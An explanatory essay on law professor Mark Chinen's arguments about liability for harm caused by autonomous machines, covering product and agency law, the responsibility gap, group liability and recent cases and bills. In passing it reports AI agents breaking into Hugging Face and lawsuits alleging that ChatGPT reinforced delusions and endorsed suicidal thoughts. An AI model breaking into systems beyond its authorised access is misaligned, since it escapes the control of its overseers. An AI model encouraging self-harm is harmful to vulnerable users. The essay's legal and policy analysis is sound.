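# Mark Chinen on Legal Responsibility for Autonomous Machines

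## Mark Chinen's question and how far existing liability law answers it

Mark Chinen is a law professor at Seattle University who studies who should be legally responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm. An autonomous machine is a machine or software system that chooses its actions without step-by-step human direction, such as a self-driving car, a trading program or a weapon that picks its own targets. Legal systems mostly hold people and companies liable for their own wrongdoing. Chinen argues that this approach fits badly with machines that decide for themselves, and that the poor fit will cause legal responsibility and machine design to change in response to each other, a process he calls co-evolution.

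Chinen came to the subject from international and business law. He earned a Master of Divinity at Yale in 1984 and a law degree at Harvard in 1988, practiced corporate, securities and trade law at the Washington firm Covington & Burling, and joined the Seattle faculty in 1996. His courses there include contracts, public international law and artificial intelligence law. Before his work on machines, he wrote a 2014 article on complexity theory and the responsibility of states. *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* (Chinen, 2016) set out his main argument, and *Law and Autonomous Machines* (Chinen, 2019) developed it into a ten-chapter book. The publisher's summary of the book repeats the central claim that harm becomes harder to attribute to the humans who design the machines or work with them as the technology grows more sophisticated. He published a second book,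 *The International Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023.

### People and machines as one system

Chinen takes the question of his 2016 article from the philosopher Peter Asaro. In 2014 Asaro called for theories of punishment, agency and responsibility that apply to "systems of humans and machines working together", so that large organizations made up of both can produce good results, answer for their failures and reform. Chinen sees Asaro's aim as practical, since Asaro assumes that the machines will be part of everyday life. He notes that Asaro's focus on organizations fits the way companies build such machines, through long supply chains that already contain other sophisticated machines. He also finds it revealing that Asaro writes of people working *with* machines rather than *using* them, as one might have expected. Asaro addressed his challenge to ethicists, but Chinen uses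 it as a standard for judging law.

Chinen begins with existing doctrine because of an idea from Jack Balkin, a law professor whose 1998 book *Cultural Software* treats everything in a culture, from technology to legal concepts, as a kind of tool. People meet a new problem with the tools they already have, and a tool made for one job turns out to have other uses, some of them unforeseen. Those uses create new conditions, and people then have to modify the tool to cope with them. Balkin calls this recursion. In AI and Faith's interview *On Autonomous Vehicles, AI Bias, and Law*, Chinen also uses the word bricolage, meaning making do with whatever is at hand, which Balkin took from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss.

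On this view, lawyers will first stretch familiar doctrines to cover autonomous machines. This will have unplanned effects, and the doctrines will change as a result. Chinen also uses Balkin to answer the common complaint that technology develops faster than the law. Designers, programmers and policymakers already frame their problems in terms of current liability rules, so in his view existing law in some sense guides how the machines develop.

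Chinen thinks how far existing liability doctrines can apply to autonomous machines depends on how closely the machine's act is tied to human activity and how autonomous the machine is. If a man damages his neighbor's bushes with pruning shears, everyone blames the man. Chinen thinks much the same holds for a sophisticated machine that is plainly carrying out somebody's will, because a court can pass liability back to the person or group who put it to work. But autonomy is a matter of degree, and as it increases, the tie to human activity weakens. People become less able to supervise the machine, and it becomes harder to describe its actions as theirs.

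Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who writes on autonomous weapons, states the argument in its purest form. An autonomous agent acts from its own ends, so nobody else can be responsible for what it does. The more autonomous a machine is, the weaker the case for holding responsible the people who programmed it or gave the order. Sparrow leaves open whether any machine will become fully autonomous. Chinen broadly accepts this reasoning but thinks it has limits. People develop these machines for human use, so some connection to people remains even when the machines are highly autonomous. Sparrow's argument is also about morality, and where the law permits whatever it does not forbid, using a machine can remain legal even if no one has to answer for the harm it causes.

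That last point makes the legal problem worse. If designers, manufacturers and users escape liability, consumers and civilians bear the losses from accidents, and the people best placed to prevent unreasonable risks have less reason to do so. A situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible is usually called a responsibility gap. Chinen thinks such a gap could arise before machines are fully autonomous, because even a moderately autonomous machine might act in a way that is hard to connect to a human being under current law.

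### A car that injures someone

Chinen wrote in 2016, the year of the first death in a self-driving vehicle, a Tesla crash in May. Most of the scholars he surveys would apply product liability to such a crash, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor explain that driver error is the main cause of road accidents and a self-driving car largely removes the driver, so claims will move to the manufacturer and to others who designed the car or the infrastructure that supports it.

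The injured person must then show a defect in the car's manufacture, warnings or design. US law has two tests for a defective design, and Chinen takes both from the Restatements, influential summaries of American case law. Under the consumer expectations test, from the Second Restatement of Torts, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer with the community's common knowledge would expect. The test in the Third Restatement is a cost-benefit one, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

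Neither test is easy to apply to a driving program. Ordinary consumers may have no settled expectation of when a car should swerve and when it should brake. Under the other test, claimants must identify an alternative design, which the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White think will be hard. Someone hurt by a weak brake can point to a stronger one, but someone hurt by a driving decision has to point to a different program, show that it would have avoided the collision, and answer the objection that it would have caused others. Chopra and White add that users configure some systems themselves, which lets a manufacturer argue that the user broke the chain of causation. They are more hopeful about claims for catastrophic damage caused by a program inside a physical object, a description that fits a car fairly well. Asaro expects product liability to cover many of the cases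 but similarly fears that it will be hard to tell whether a manufacturer took proper care.

Others think current law is sufficient. Andrea Bertolini argues that it can deal adequately with robots as products, and a RAND Corporation guide for policymakers applies the existing rules to autonomous vehicles. Bertolini also doubts that machines will ever reach what the article calls "strong autonomy", and existing rules need less adaptation if machines stay at the lower end of Chinen's second variable. Some of the disagreement about law therefore comes from different expectations of what machines will become. Marchant and Lindor fear that current law will be too hard on manufacturers and deter them from making safer cars. They want legislation to protect manufacturers or federal rules to override state liability law.

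Another approach is agency law, which governs when a principal, such as an employer, is liable for what an agent does on its behalf. A self-driving car resembles a chauffeur in this respect. If the car hits someone while carrying its owner, the owner pays, because the car was acting within the scope of its job. If a human chauffeur leaves the route on business of his own, which lawyers call a frolic and detour, the employer may escape liability. Chinen suggests that if a car did the equivalent, the victim could sue the manufacturer for designing a car that could act outside its authority.

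The comparison with a chauffeur tends to bring the victim back to proving a defect. When a chauffeur takes a detour for his own purposes, the employer is excused, but the victim can sue the chauffeur. Today's cars have no purposes of their own, so when one leaves its route, the natural explanation is a fault in the program, which the victim would have to prove.

Designers can also change how closely a person is tied to what the machine does. The AI and Faith interviewer asks Chinen about a report that Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off when it detected an imminent collision. Chinen thinks the designers were right to hand control to a person in such situations, and calls this the common approach. He then wonders whether it might be better to keep people from intervening, since they are the source of error. The handover is also legally odd, because it restores the human tie when the person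 is least able to prevent the collision.

### Software that makes an unauthorized contract

In the second situation, an online business uses a program to make contracts with customers, and the program makes one that the business never authorized. Chopra and White point out that a seller on a shopping website has no intention about any particular sale and knows only the rules that the program applies. They propose that courts rely on apparent authority. Under this agency doctrine, a principal must honor a deal if something the principal did led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had power to make it. By putting up the website, the seller presents it as the way to buy, so the sale binds the seller even though nobody at the company knew its details.

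The doctrine does not cover obvious pricing errors. If a computer error leads the program to offer a laptop for the price of a cable, no buyer could reasonably think that the seller had authorized that price, so the buyer bears the loss and has to give up the bargain. Chopra and White regard this as the right way to divide the costs.

However, the American Third Restatement of Agency requires an agent to be a "person", which covers individuals, organizations with legal capacity, government bodies, and any other entity with the capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A shopping program has no such capacity. Chopra and White concede that some of the law would have to change, and Chinen explains that it would have to give machines the capacity to hold rights and obligations, which is a step toward legal personhood. This is a small example of Balkin's recursion. Lawyers apply a doctrine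 developed for human agents to websites because it is convenient, and then come under pressure to revise who counts as a person.

Ugo Pagallo, another legal scholar, agrees that agency concepts are best suited to electronic contracts but expects them to work less well when an autonomous trading system causes massive losses. The alternative, treating the system as a tool and its human users as responsible, also has problems. A sophisticated trading system is not much like a tool, and a person who delegates some authority to it does not automatically become responsible for everything it does. Calling it a tool also does not help divide the loss among the humans involved. Pagallo further thinks people have a claim not to be financially ruined by their own robots' decisions.

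According to his interviewer at AI and Faith, Chinen's 2019 book also compares AI to a misbehaving animal. Chinen explains in the interview that he would first ask how autonomous and sophisticated the system was. As long as a company could be said to control it, the company would be responsible for the harm. He reserves the comparison with wild animals for a later stage, when a system might no longer be within its owner's control. The law could then hold the owner strictly liable, that is, without proof of fault, simply because they own the system. This would help victims, who would not have to prove a defective design or an agent's authority. But the owner would be liable only because of a link to the harm, and Chinen's larger argument is that lawyers are uneasy with this kind of liability.

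Asaro wanted more than a way to decide who pays, and product liability and contract law only partly meet his challenge. Product liability deals with large enterprises, but Chinen observes that it treats the manufacturer as a single unit. Contract law mainly covers relations between two parties. Both can move money from one side to the other, but they offer less guidance on how to distribute responsibility within a network of suppliers, programmers, users and machines, or how to reform that network after a failure.

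### How product liability now treats software

The European Union has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive, 2024/2853, is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but will not have to compensate customers for money they lose. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses of its AI agent. The reform therefore helps the victim of a car crash more than the owner of a trading program, and it largely leaves out the financial losses that troubled Pagallo.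 Even for injuries, a company is liable only if its product was defective, which can still be hard to prove.

In the United States, courts are stretching existing liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case over the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a strict liability claim for defective design. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, report that the court separated the content of the chatbot's messages from the way the company had designed it to interact with users, including its default settings and lack of safeguards. The court treated the chatbot as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design. *Product Liability and Safety* describes a wider pattern in which courts ask whether a particular feature works like something that product liability law already regulates,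 and avoid deciding whether software in general is a product.

The ruling is a fairly weak precedent because the judge decided only whether the claims could go forward, and Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. On Mondaq's reading, the ruling also left open whether the chatbot was a product, and courts have not yet adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI.

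California has been more reluctant. *The platform is the product*, on SCOCAblog, recounts that the court in *K.G.M. v. Meta* would not extend product liability to social media, and that the plaintiffs won on ordinary negligence, which requires proof of fault. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users.

Courts now face the same dispute over ChatGPT. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court has coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In early December 2026, the families still did not know whether the company could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.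 In Florida, OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues, among other things, that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Chinen expected existing law to be stretched first, and that has largely happened. European legislators revised a law from 1985, and American plaintiffs rely on design defect, failure to warn and negligence. The prediction was fairly safe, since courts usually start from precedent, so its success does little to confirm the more ambitious parts of his argument. The American cases are also more relevant to his first variable than his second. The plaintiffs in *Garcia* kept the human tie strong by focusing on the designers' choices rather than on what the chatbot wrote. That approach works as long as a victim can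 trace the harm to somebody's choice. It would be much harder to apply to a machine that did something its makers neither chose nor could have foreseen.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the older rules are good enough. Members of the European Parliament were arguing over the decision again in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full rulebook.

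Van Sparrentak also wants liability rules to cover the testing and development of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have made the question of who is responsible for harm done before a system reaches the market more pressing. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 does not clearly cover a model that its developer is still testing.

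## Passing responsibility from machines to people and groups

If nobody made a bad choice that explains what an autonomous machine did, a victim can still seek compensation from someone connected with the machine, such as its owner or a company that helped build it. Chinen calls this associational responsibility, which means being responsible for harm because of a link to someone or something else that caused it. In his 2016 article, he argues that lawyers and philosophers are uneasy with this kind of responsibility and that every attempt to justify it has problems.

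### Why blame follows personal fault

Existing law has many rules about groups, including those on accomplices, partnerships and corporations. But Chinen observes that when lawyers decide who is responsible, they usually go back to individuals or treat a company as an individual. Conspiracy is a controversial crime in some countries because it depends too little on what each person did wrong.

Chinen traces this habit to ethics. Aristotle thought people deserve blame only for what they do voluntarily, and he counted an act done through ignorance as involuntary. Modern philosophers disagree about what responsibility is, but Chinen finds that nearly all of them start from an individual who knew what she was doing and was free to do otherwise.

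Gary Watson, one of these philosophers, distinguishes attributing an act to someone from holding that person accountable for it, though people often confuse the two. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses that person's own aims, so that others can judge the person by it. Accountability also brings blame and sanctions, and Watson thinks it unfair to impose sanctions on people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. Suppose a delivery robot learns a shortcut on its own and knocks over a pedestrian. The accident may reflect badly on the company that chose to put robots on the sidewalk, but it could still be unfair to punish the engineer who trained the robot.

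Chinen thinks the distinction might let a society use a milder kind of responsibility where the harsher kind would be unfair. He sees a similar possibility in the work of Peter Strawson, who based responsibility on the gratitude and resentment that people feel toward each other. If responsibility depends on what a community expects of its members, the community can decide to change those expectations.

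Chinen also argues that people have less reason to be careful if they expect to pay for what others do, no matter what precautions they take themselves. Mark Reiff, who writes on collective responsibility for terrorism, adds that they might as well join in the wrongdoing and enjoy the proceeds. This argument about incentives is convincing for people with no influence over the harm, but much less so for a car manufacturer, which would save money with every crash it prevented. Chinen suggests that even someone who could stop another person from doing harm would have less reason to step in if she were liable anyway. That seems wrong, since she would avoid the liability by stopping the harm. Fairness is a better objection than incentives, at least when the party who would have to pay can still change the machine.

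### The responsibility gap

Sparrow argues that a machine's autonomy weakens the case for blaming anyone else, and the argument depends on where the machine's aims come from. A fully autonomous agent has, in some sense, chosen its own ends by reasoning from its own experience, so anyone who blames the programmer for such an agent's act has to deny that the act was autonomous.

This argument is too hasty, because a person who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer acts freely. Sparrow could reply that the client is responsible for their own act of hiring. But then the people who release an autonomous machine could also be responsible for releasing it.

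Andreas Matthias, another philosopher, tries to show how the gap opens as machines become more sophisticated. He imagines an advanced Mars rover that learns to navigate. It stores images of the terrain, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this information when it reaches similar ground. One day it falls into a hole. The operator on Earth had given no manual command, and the programmer can show that the algorithm worked as intended. The rover went forward because of information it had gathered after landing, which nobody had put into the program. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the rover to take responsibility for the fall.

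The example works well for the particular wrong turn, since nobody could have known about that hole. But the programmers knew that a rover with limited experience would sometimes misjudge the ground, and somebody decided that the risk was worth taking. Whether the accident was foreseeable therefore depends on how generally we describe it. Chinen says in a footnote that because so many things are foreseeable, calling a risk foreseeable is really a judgment about who should bear it. The rover is also an easy case because the only loss falls on the people who sent it. A bystander who was harmed would have a stronger claim to compensation, even if no one deserved blame.

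Peter Asaro, whose challenge Chinen took up, argues in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016) that unpredictable behavior is not an insurmountable problem by itself, because the law can hold liable whoever introduced the unpredictability. The difficulty comes when the machine also acts independently but cannot itself be liable. Asaro compares this to the position of parents, who may have to pay for what a small child does but usually not for what an adult child does, because the adult can be held liable instead. A machine that keeps learning after its release could become as independent as the adult child but still have no legal responsibility.

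### From a group to its members

Companies and long supply chains build most autonomous machines, so Chinen turns to philosophers' work on group responsibility. He thinks the questions they raise come up even in a "group" of one person and one machine that cause harm together.

The most basic question is whether a group can be responsible at all. David Copp believes a group can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. John Hasnas replies that a corporation is a legal fiction and cannot bear moral responsibility. Chinen does not need to settle this, because the law already gives duties to corporations and states. Holding a company responsible for a machine it owns would therefore not be a major change.

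It is harder to say which groups qualify. Several philosophers would include an army or a corporation, because it lasts a long time and makes decisions centrally, but not the crowd at a football match. The legal scholar Ian Lee proposes teams as an intermediate category. A team exists when its members see themselves as members and act on principles that make sense for the group. Each member contributes to the team's goals and so bears some responsibility for what teammates do. Lee would also condemn the team, because blaming only individuals leaves in place the norms that led to the harm.

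The idea could cover a carmaker, a software firm and a sensor supplier working on the same vehicle. Chinen objects that people can always dispute whether such a group is a team. Some will say that the contracts between the firms make them a team, and others that contracts are not enough to create a common ethos. The dispute matters in practice because a firm could try to escape liability by keeping its partners at arm's length.

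If a group is responsible, it does not follow that its members are. Most of the philosophers Chinen discusses require some fault on the member's part, which they look for in shared goals or shared benefits. Shared goals are a good reason to hold all the members of a criminal conspiracy responsible, because the goal is wrong. The firms that build a self-driving car also share a goal, but it is a desirable one, and none of them wants anybody to get hurt. One could argue that they should have foreseen the danger, but that argument is not about goals. People with the same goal can also disagree about how to reach it. For example, when one soldier commits a war crime, the law does not blame the rest of the unit for wanting to win the same battle.

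Shared benefits seem more promising, since the firms all earn money from the car and could reasonably share its costs. Reiff points out that members rarely benefit equally, and that receiving a benefit is a different wrong from causing the harm. Richard Vernon, a political theorist, worries that a member's share of the cost may far exceed what the member gained. Chinen adds that benefits can come from several sources and cross group boundaries, which makes it hard to work out who owes what.

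A company has no body to imprison, so its members often bear the consequences when it is punished. The political philosopher Avia Pasternak thinks a group may pass on liability, but not punishment, to members who are not to blame. Punishment expresses condemnation, which people who did nothing wrong don't deserve, while liability only requires them to help pay for the damage. This is the most useful idea in the discussion for machine accidents, because many victims mainly need money. Chinen is less satisfied, because members who have to pay for somebody else's act are still liable by association.

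### Dividing a loss between three firms

Pasternak compares three ways to divide a cost within a group. Suppose a self-driving truck causes $900,000 of damage and nobody can identify a mistake by any of the firms behind it. The manufacturer, the software firm and the sensor supplier benefited from the truck in the ratio 6:2:1.

| Firm | Proportional share | Equal share | Random draw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
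| Manufacturer | $600,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 or nothing |
| Software firm | $200,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 or nothing |
| Sensor supplier | $100,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 or nothing |

Pasternak considers proportional shares the fairest but sometimes hard to work out, since someone has to measure what each firm gained. A random draw needs no measurement but is the least fair. If each firm has the same chance of losing, each pays $300,000 on average, the same as in an equal split, but the smallest firm could end up paying everything. She therefore settles on equal shares.

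An equal split still treats the sensor supplier badly, because it pays three times its proportional share while the manufacturer pays half of its own. If the firms had earned $1.8 million from the truck in total, the supplier would have earned $200,000 and owed $300,000 for the damage. Vernon worries about this kind of disproportion. Chinen calls equal sharing a compromise that needs its own justification. Pasternak justifies it for citizens by the meaning of citizenship, but a supply contract creates no comparable bond. Even proportional shares depend on what each firm gained, which may have little to do with how much it could have done to prevent the crash.

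### Proposed repairs

David Vladeck, a law professor, would make the manufacturer of a self-driving car strictly liable. He concedes that this could be unfair to the manufacturer, so he would let it recover some of the damages from suppliers and programmers. He bases this on common enterprise liability, which allows a court to hold several parties jointly liable for wrongdoing in pursuit of a common aim without working out who did what. A victim would not have to connect any particular programmer to the crash.

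Chinen objects that this extends responsibility by association even further. The borrowed doctrine also fits awkwardly. It saves a court from sorting out who committed which part of a wrong, but it assumes there was a wrong. Vladek wants to use it when nobody can assign fault to a specific person, and in some of those cases nobody may be at fault.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has drafted an American model bill with a similar structure. It allows joint and several liability among the parties in the value chain of a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models), which means a victim can collect the full amount from any one liable party. In the truck example, the manufacturer might have to pay all $900,000 and then try to recover some of it from the others. The institute's separate model bill on strict liability (Future of Life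 Institute, 2026) would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses. Vladek worries about being unfair to the company at the top of the chain, while this second bill is meant to stop that company from using its bargaining power to make others pay.

Asaro has practical objections to both strict liability and joint and several liability. He expects strict liability to slow the adoption of useful machines, because companies would face a large and uncertain risk. He also doubts a comparison between machines and wild animals that he credits to Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu. Everyone knows a tiger is dangerous, but the owner of a learning system may not know whether it is still safe. He thinks large manufacturers would respond to joint and several liability by preventing customers from modifying their products.

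In 2010 a group of scholars proposed five rules on moral responsibility for computing artifacts. Under Rule 2, responsibility is not a zero-sum game, so an engineer does not become less responsible just because more engineers join the project. Each person is responsible for the effects of the product that they could reasonably foresee.

Rule 2 blocks a familiar excuse, but Chinen doubts that it suits the way people build computer systems. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on moral machines, describe hundreds of engineers in different companies working on separate components, while perhaps nobody understands how the whole system will behave in a new situation. Rule 2 will apply to almost no one if foreseeing an effect means predicting the particular accident, but it will apply to everyone on the project if knowing generally that complex systems fail is enough. Chinen considers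 such a wide extension controversial.

No-fault insurance avoids the search for a responsible person. A public or private fund would compensate anyone injured by an autonomous machine, spreading the cost over many people. The moral basis is the duty to help someone who has been hurt. Chinen replies that although an injury is a reason for somebody to help, it does not explain why people who did not cause it should pay. Insurance can also encourage people to take more risks, and victims may lose something of value if nobody has to answer for what happened to them. Asaro adds that insurers would need to estimate the risks, which is difficult if the machines are unpredictable, and that some risks may be too catastrophic to insure.

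These are better reasons to design a fund carefully than to reject one. If manufacturers paid into it according to how often their machines hurt people, they would still have an incentive to make the machines safer. The fund would compensate victims even though it would leave open the question of who was to blame.

The most radical proposal comes from the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson, who thinks the responsible party is sometimes a person and a machine together. He starts from the idea that responsibility belongs to whoever or whatever carried out the act. If an act needs both a human and a machine, both carried it out, and Hanson calls the combination an extended agency. He accepts that the humans in it must know what they are doing and choose freely, but responsibility also requires an action, which the human often cannot perform without the machine. He thinks this explains why a person's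 responsibilities grow when she moves from a bicycle to a car, and would grow much further if she became president and received the nuclear codes.

Chinen takes Hanson's theory of extended agency seriously and thinks that people who depend heavily on machines might come to feel it fair to share responsibility for them. He then returns to Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. The harm may be attributable to the person and the machine together, but only the person will feel the consequences of being held to account, perhaps for something she could neither foresee nor control. It is also unclear who belongs to an extended agency. A commuter joins one when she gets into a car and another when she sits down at a computer, and some last only a moment. Hanson's theory may describe how accidents involving machines happen better than a theory that looks only at humans, but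 it does not help a court decide who should pay.

### How far to look inside an organization

Chinen concludes that beliefs about personal responsibility are so fundamental that any change will be marginal, and that the responsibility gap is therefore likely to persist. He relies mainly on philosophers' arguments, which are fairly weak evidence of what the public and legislators will accept. Strict liability is an old exception to the rule that people pay only for their own faults. English courts have recognized a form of it since *Rylands v. Fletcher* in the 1860s, when a mill owner had to pay after water from his reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. People may object to blaming someone for an accident and still be willing to make that person pay.

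In his conclusion, Chinen narrows the problem of associational responsibility. He cites Wallach's observation that the investigation of the *Challenger* disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch in 1986, showed how hard it is to find out who or what is to blame when a complex system fails. Society can hold the corporations that designed and made the components responsible and stop there. The problem becomes acute only if society also wants to single out individual engineers or the people in the chain of command who ordered the launch. Autonomous machines would make those individuals harder to identify once the machines were too independent for anyone to trace their decisions to coworkers or designers, but not independent enough to take the blame themselves.

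This makes the gap much less alarming for someone who mainly wants victims compensated, since a corporation can pay without anyone finding the engineer at fault. Whether making corporations pay would also make machines safer is less certain. Chinen cites a 1994 review by Gary Schwartz, which found persuasive evidence that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, does something significant to encourage safety. Paul Rubin argues that consumer demand matters more, and that liability costs can increase risk by making drugs and medical treatments more expensive.

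Recent cases and bills also mostly pass responsibility no further than the company. In August 2025, a Florida jury found against Tesla in the *Benavides* case, over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, and divided the fault between the company and the driver. Existing law allowed this because the driver was still supposed to be in charge of the car. The case is therefore a poor test of what would happen with a machine that nobody was supervising.

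Some members of Congress want to go further. Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The draft addresses the situation that worried Matthias, in which a machine does something nobody wanted, and puts the cost on the developer. Passing it would be a larger change than Chinen expected, though a developer's link to its own model is much closer than most of the links that trouble him.

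Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to investigate two AI companies over the acts of their agents. Jahangir also discussed with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, how hard it is to assign responsibility across the AI value chain. Holding the company responsible, without passing responsibility on to individuals, works best when the company is large. Asaro warns that hobbyists and open-source developers will have little money to compensate the people their programs harm, including people who never chose to use the programs.

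## Law-abiding machines and legal personhood

The second path in Chinen's 2016 article is to make machines do less harm, so that courts have less need to decide who is responsible for it. Because people dislike being responsible for what others did, he expects them to put more effort into designing machines that obey the law and treat people well. He also predicts that if the designers succeed, more people will want to give the machines legal and moral standing. His 2019 book has three chapters on this path, covering law-abiding machines, moral machines, and machines as legal and moral subjects, followed by a final chapter called "Trigger events".

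### Why following rules is not enough

The simplest approach is to write existing law into the program. Chinen told AI and Faith that engineers have an advantage with cars because many regulations already cover specific operations, such as changing lanes or driving at a certain speed. He thinks existing rules also roughly balance the safety of passengers and pedestrians, and that developers should keep this balance in mind. But traffic codes are open to interpretation, and he would rather have courts interpret them than developers.

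A programmer can write a speed limit into a car, but a duty to drive with reasonable care is harder to program because what is reasonable depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. Chinen argues more generally that law does not always reduce to rules for making decisions. He also draws on a 2008 report on military robots by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, who warn that designers cannot anticipate every situation a machine will meet, that people will use machines in unsuitable places, and that even engineers will struggle to predict how a complex system reacts to new information.

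Designing a law-abiding machine is also difficult because courts often decide whether an act was lawful only after it has happened, sometimes with evidence nobody had at the time. Human drivers face the same problem, but they have a general sense of what other people consider careful. Chinen expects designers to aim for something similar in the most autonomous machines, which would be in some sense motivated to behave well and not just to obey a list of rules.

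The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* reaches a similar conclusion from a more everyday example. Buying groceries is a fairly simple social interaction, yet self-checkout machines still need an employee nearby to handle unusual situations. A robot that works among people would therefore have to learn from experience, including from people's moral criticism.

### Combining fixed rules with learned conduct

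Lin, Bekey and Abney recommend a hybrid design, as do Wallach and Allen. Designers would give the machine some fixed principles from the top down, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which begin with a ban on injuring humans. Such principles apply to many situations but are often too vague to settle them, so the machine would also learn from the bottom up by adjusting its conduct to particular cases. A care robot, for instance, might have a fixed rule against restraining patients and learn from experience how often to remind each one to take medicine. According to Chinen, Wallach and Allen think this comes close to virtue ethics, in which people become good by developing a good character.

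Wallach treats programming ethical principles into a machine and getting it to recognize when they apply as separate problems. The machine must identify that a situation is ethically significant, determine which facts matter, and determine when it has considered enough of them. For example, a robot with a perfect rule about privacy could still fail to recognize that a conversation was private.

Learning also makes the responsibility gap worse in one respect. It was hard to blame anyone for what Matthias's Mars rover did because the rover had learned from its own experience. A hybrid machine might cause fewer accidents than one with fixed rules, but the accidents it did cause would be harder to trace to somebody's choice.

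Anthropic now trains its Claude models in a way that resembles the hybrid. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases but mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits. Anthropic's approach fits the prediction that designers would go beyond rote rules.

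It is weaker evidence for Chinen's explanation that unease about liability pushes designers in this direction. Anthropic says it puts human oversight first because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Chinen's footnote quotes a commercial reason from Wallach, who says that robots that can deal with ethical issues will open up new markets, while robots that cannot will lead to demands for regulation. Companies would have both motives even if nobody minded being responsible by association.

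### How people judge a robot's choices

Designers who want a machine to behave well have to decide what good behavior is, and philosophers disagree about that. The usual illustration is Philippa Foot's trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A human bystander decides on the spot, but a programmer has to decide beforehand. Chinen points out that the programmer might then be responsible for the choice, so designing a moral machine can return responsibility to the people who hoped to avoid it.

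In *Surprising judgments about robot drivers*, Danielson (2015) surveyed more than 800 people about a version of the trolley problem in which an automated train has to decide whether to turn. Only 37% agreed that it should, compared with 90% in a separate study by John Mikhail in which a human made the decision. In Danielson's survey, another 37% of the votes were neutral and 26% were against turning. Excluding the neutral votes, about 59% were in favor, so much of the difference between the studies comes from people who did not choose a side.

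The survey required participants to write a reason or endorse someone else's, and the reasons are more revealing than the percentages. Many people rejected the dilemma and insisted that the train should stop. Others blamed the people on the track. In one university class, the most striking reason, with 46% of the vote, was that a man on an empty track should not die because five others had strolled onto a dangerous one.

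To see whether these responses were specific to robots, Danielson used a student's survey of 73 paid online participants, which posed the human version of the problem. About half agreed that the bystander could also shout a warning, so wishful thinking is not specific to machines, but none blamed the victims. In a third survey, 92 students considered a case in which a driverless car had accidentally killed a child. Most blamed a human, such as the parents, the child or the carmaker, although the answers varied widely between classes and the question itself had raised the subject of responsibility.

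Danielson describes these results as exploratory. The participants were a convenience sample, many of them students, and they could see earlier participants' reasons and votes before answering. The comparison between robots and humans is especially tentative because it relies on separate surveys of different people. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz also report results that conflict with Danielson's. People in their studies blamed a robot more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one to save them, but blamed a human more for making the sacrifice.

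So a designer cannot look up what the public wants. If better studies confirm that people blame victims, that would also count against the view that nobody gets blamed when there is a shortage of responsible people. Danielson worries that people who insist only humans can be responsible may end up blaming innocent bystanders once the machines are in use.

### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

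A machine that behaves well might still deserve no credit for it. Patrick Hew, an Australian defense researcher, argues in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014) that no machine that people know how to build is a moral agent, meaning something that can deserve praise or blame. He starts with a mousetrap, which detects and kills a mouse without human help. Nobody would blame the trap, because people supplied the rule it follows.

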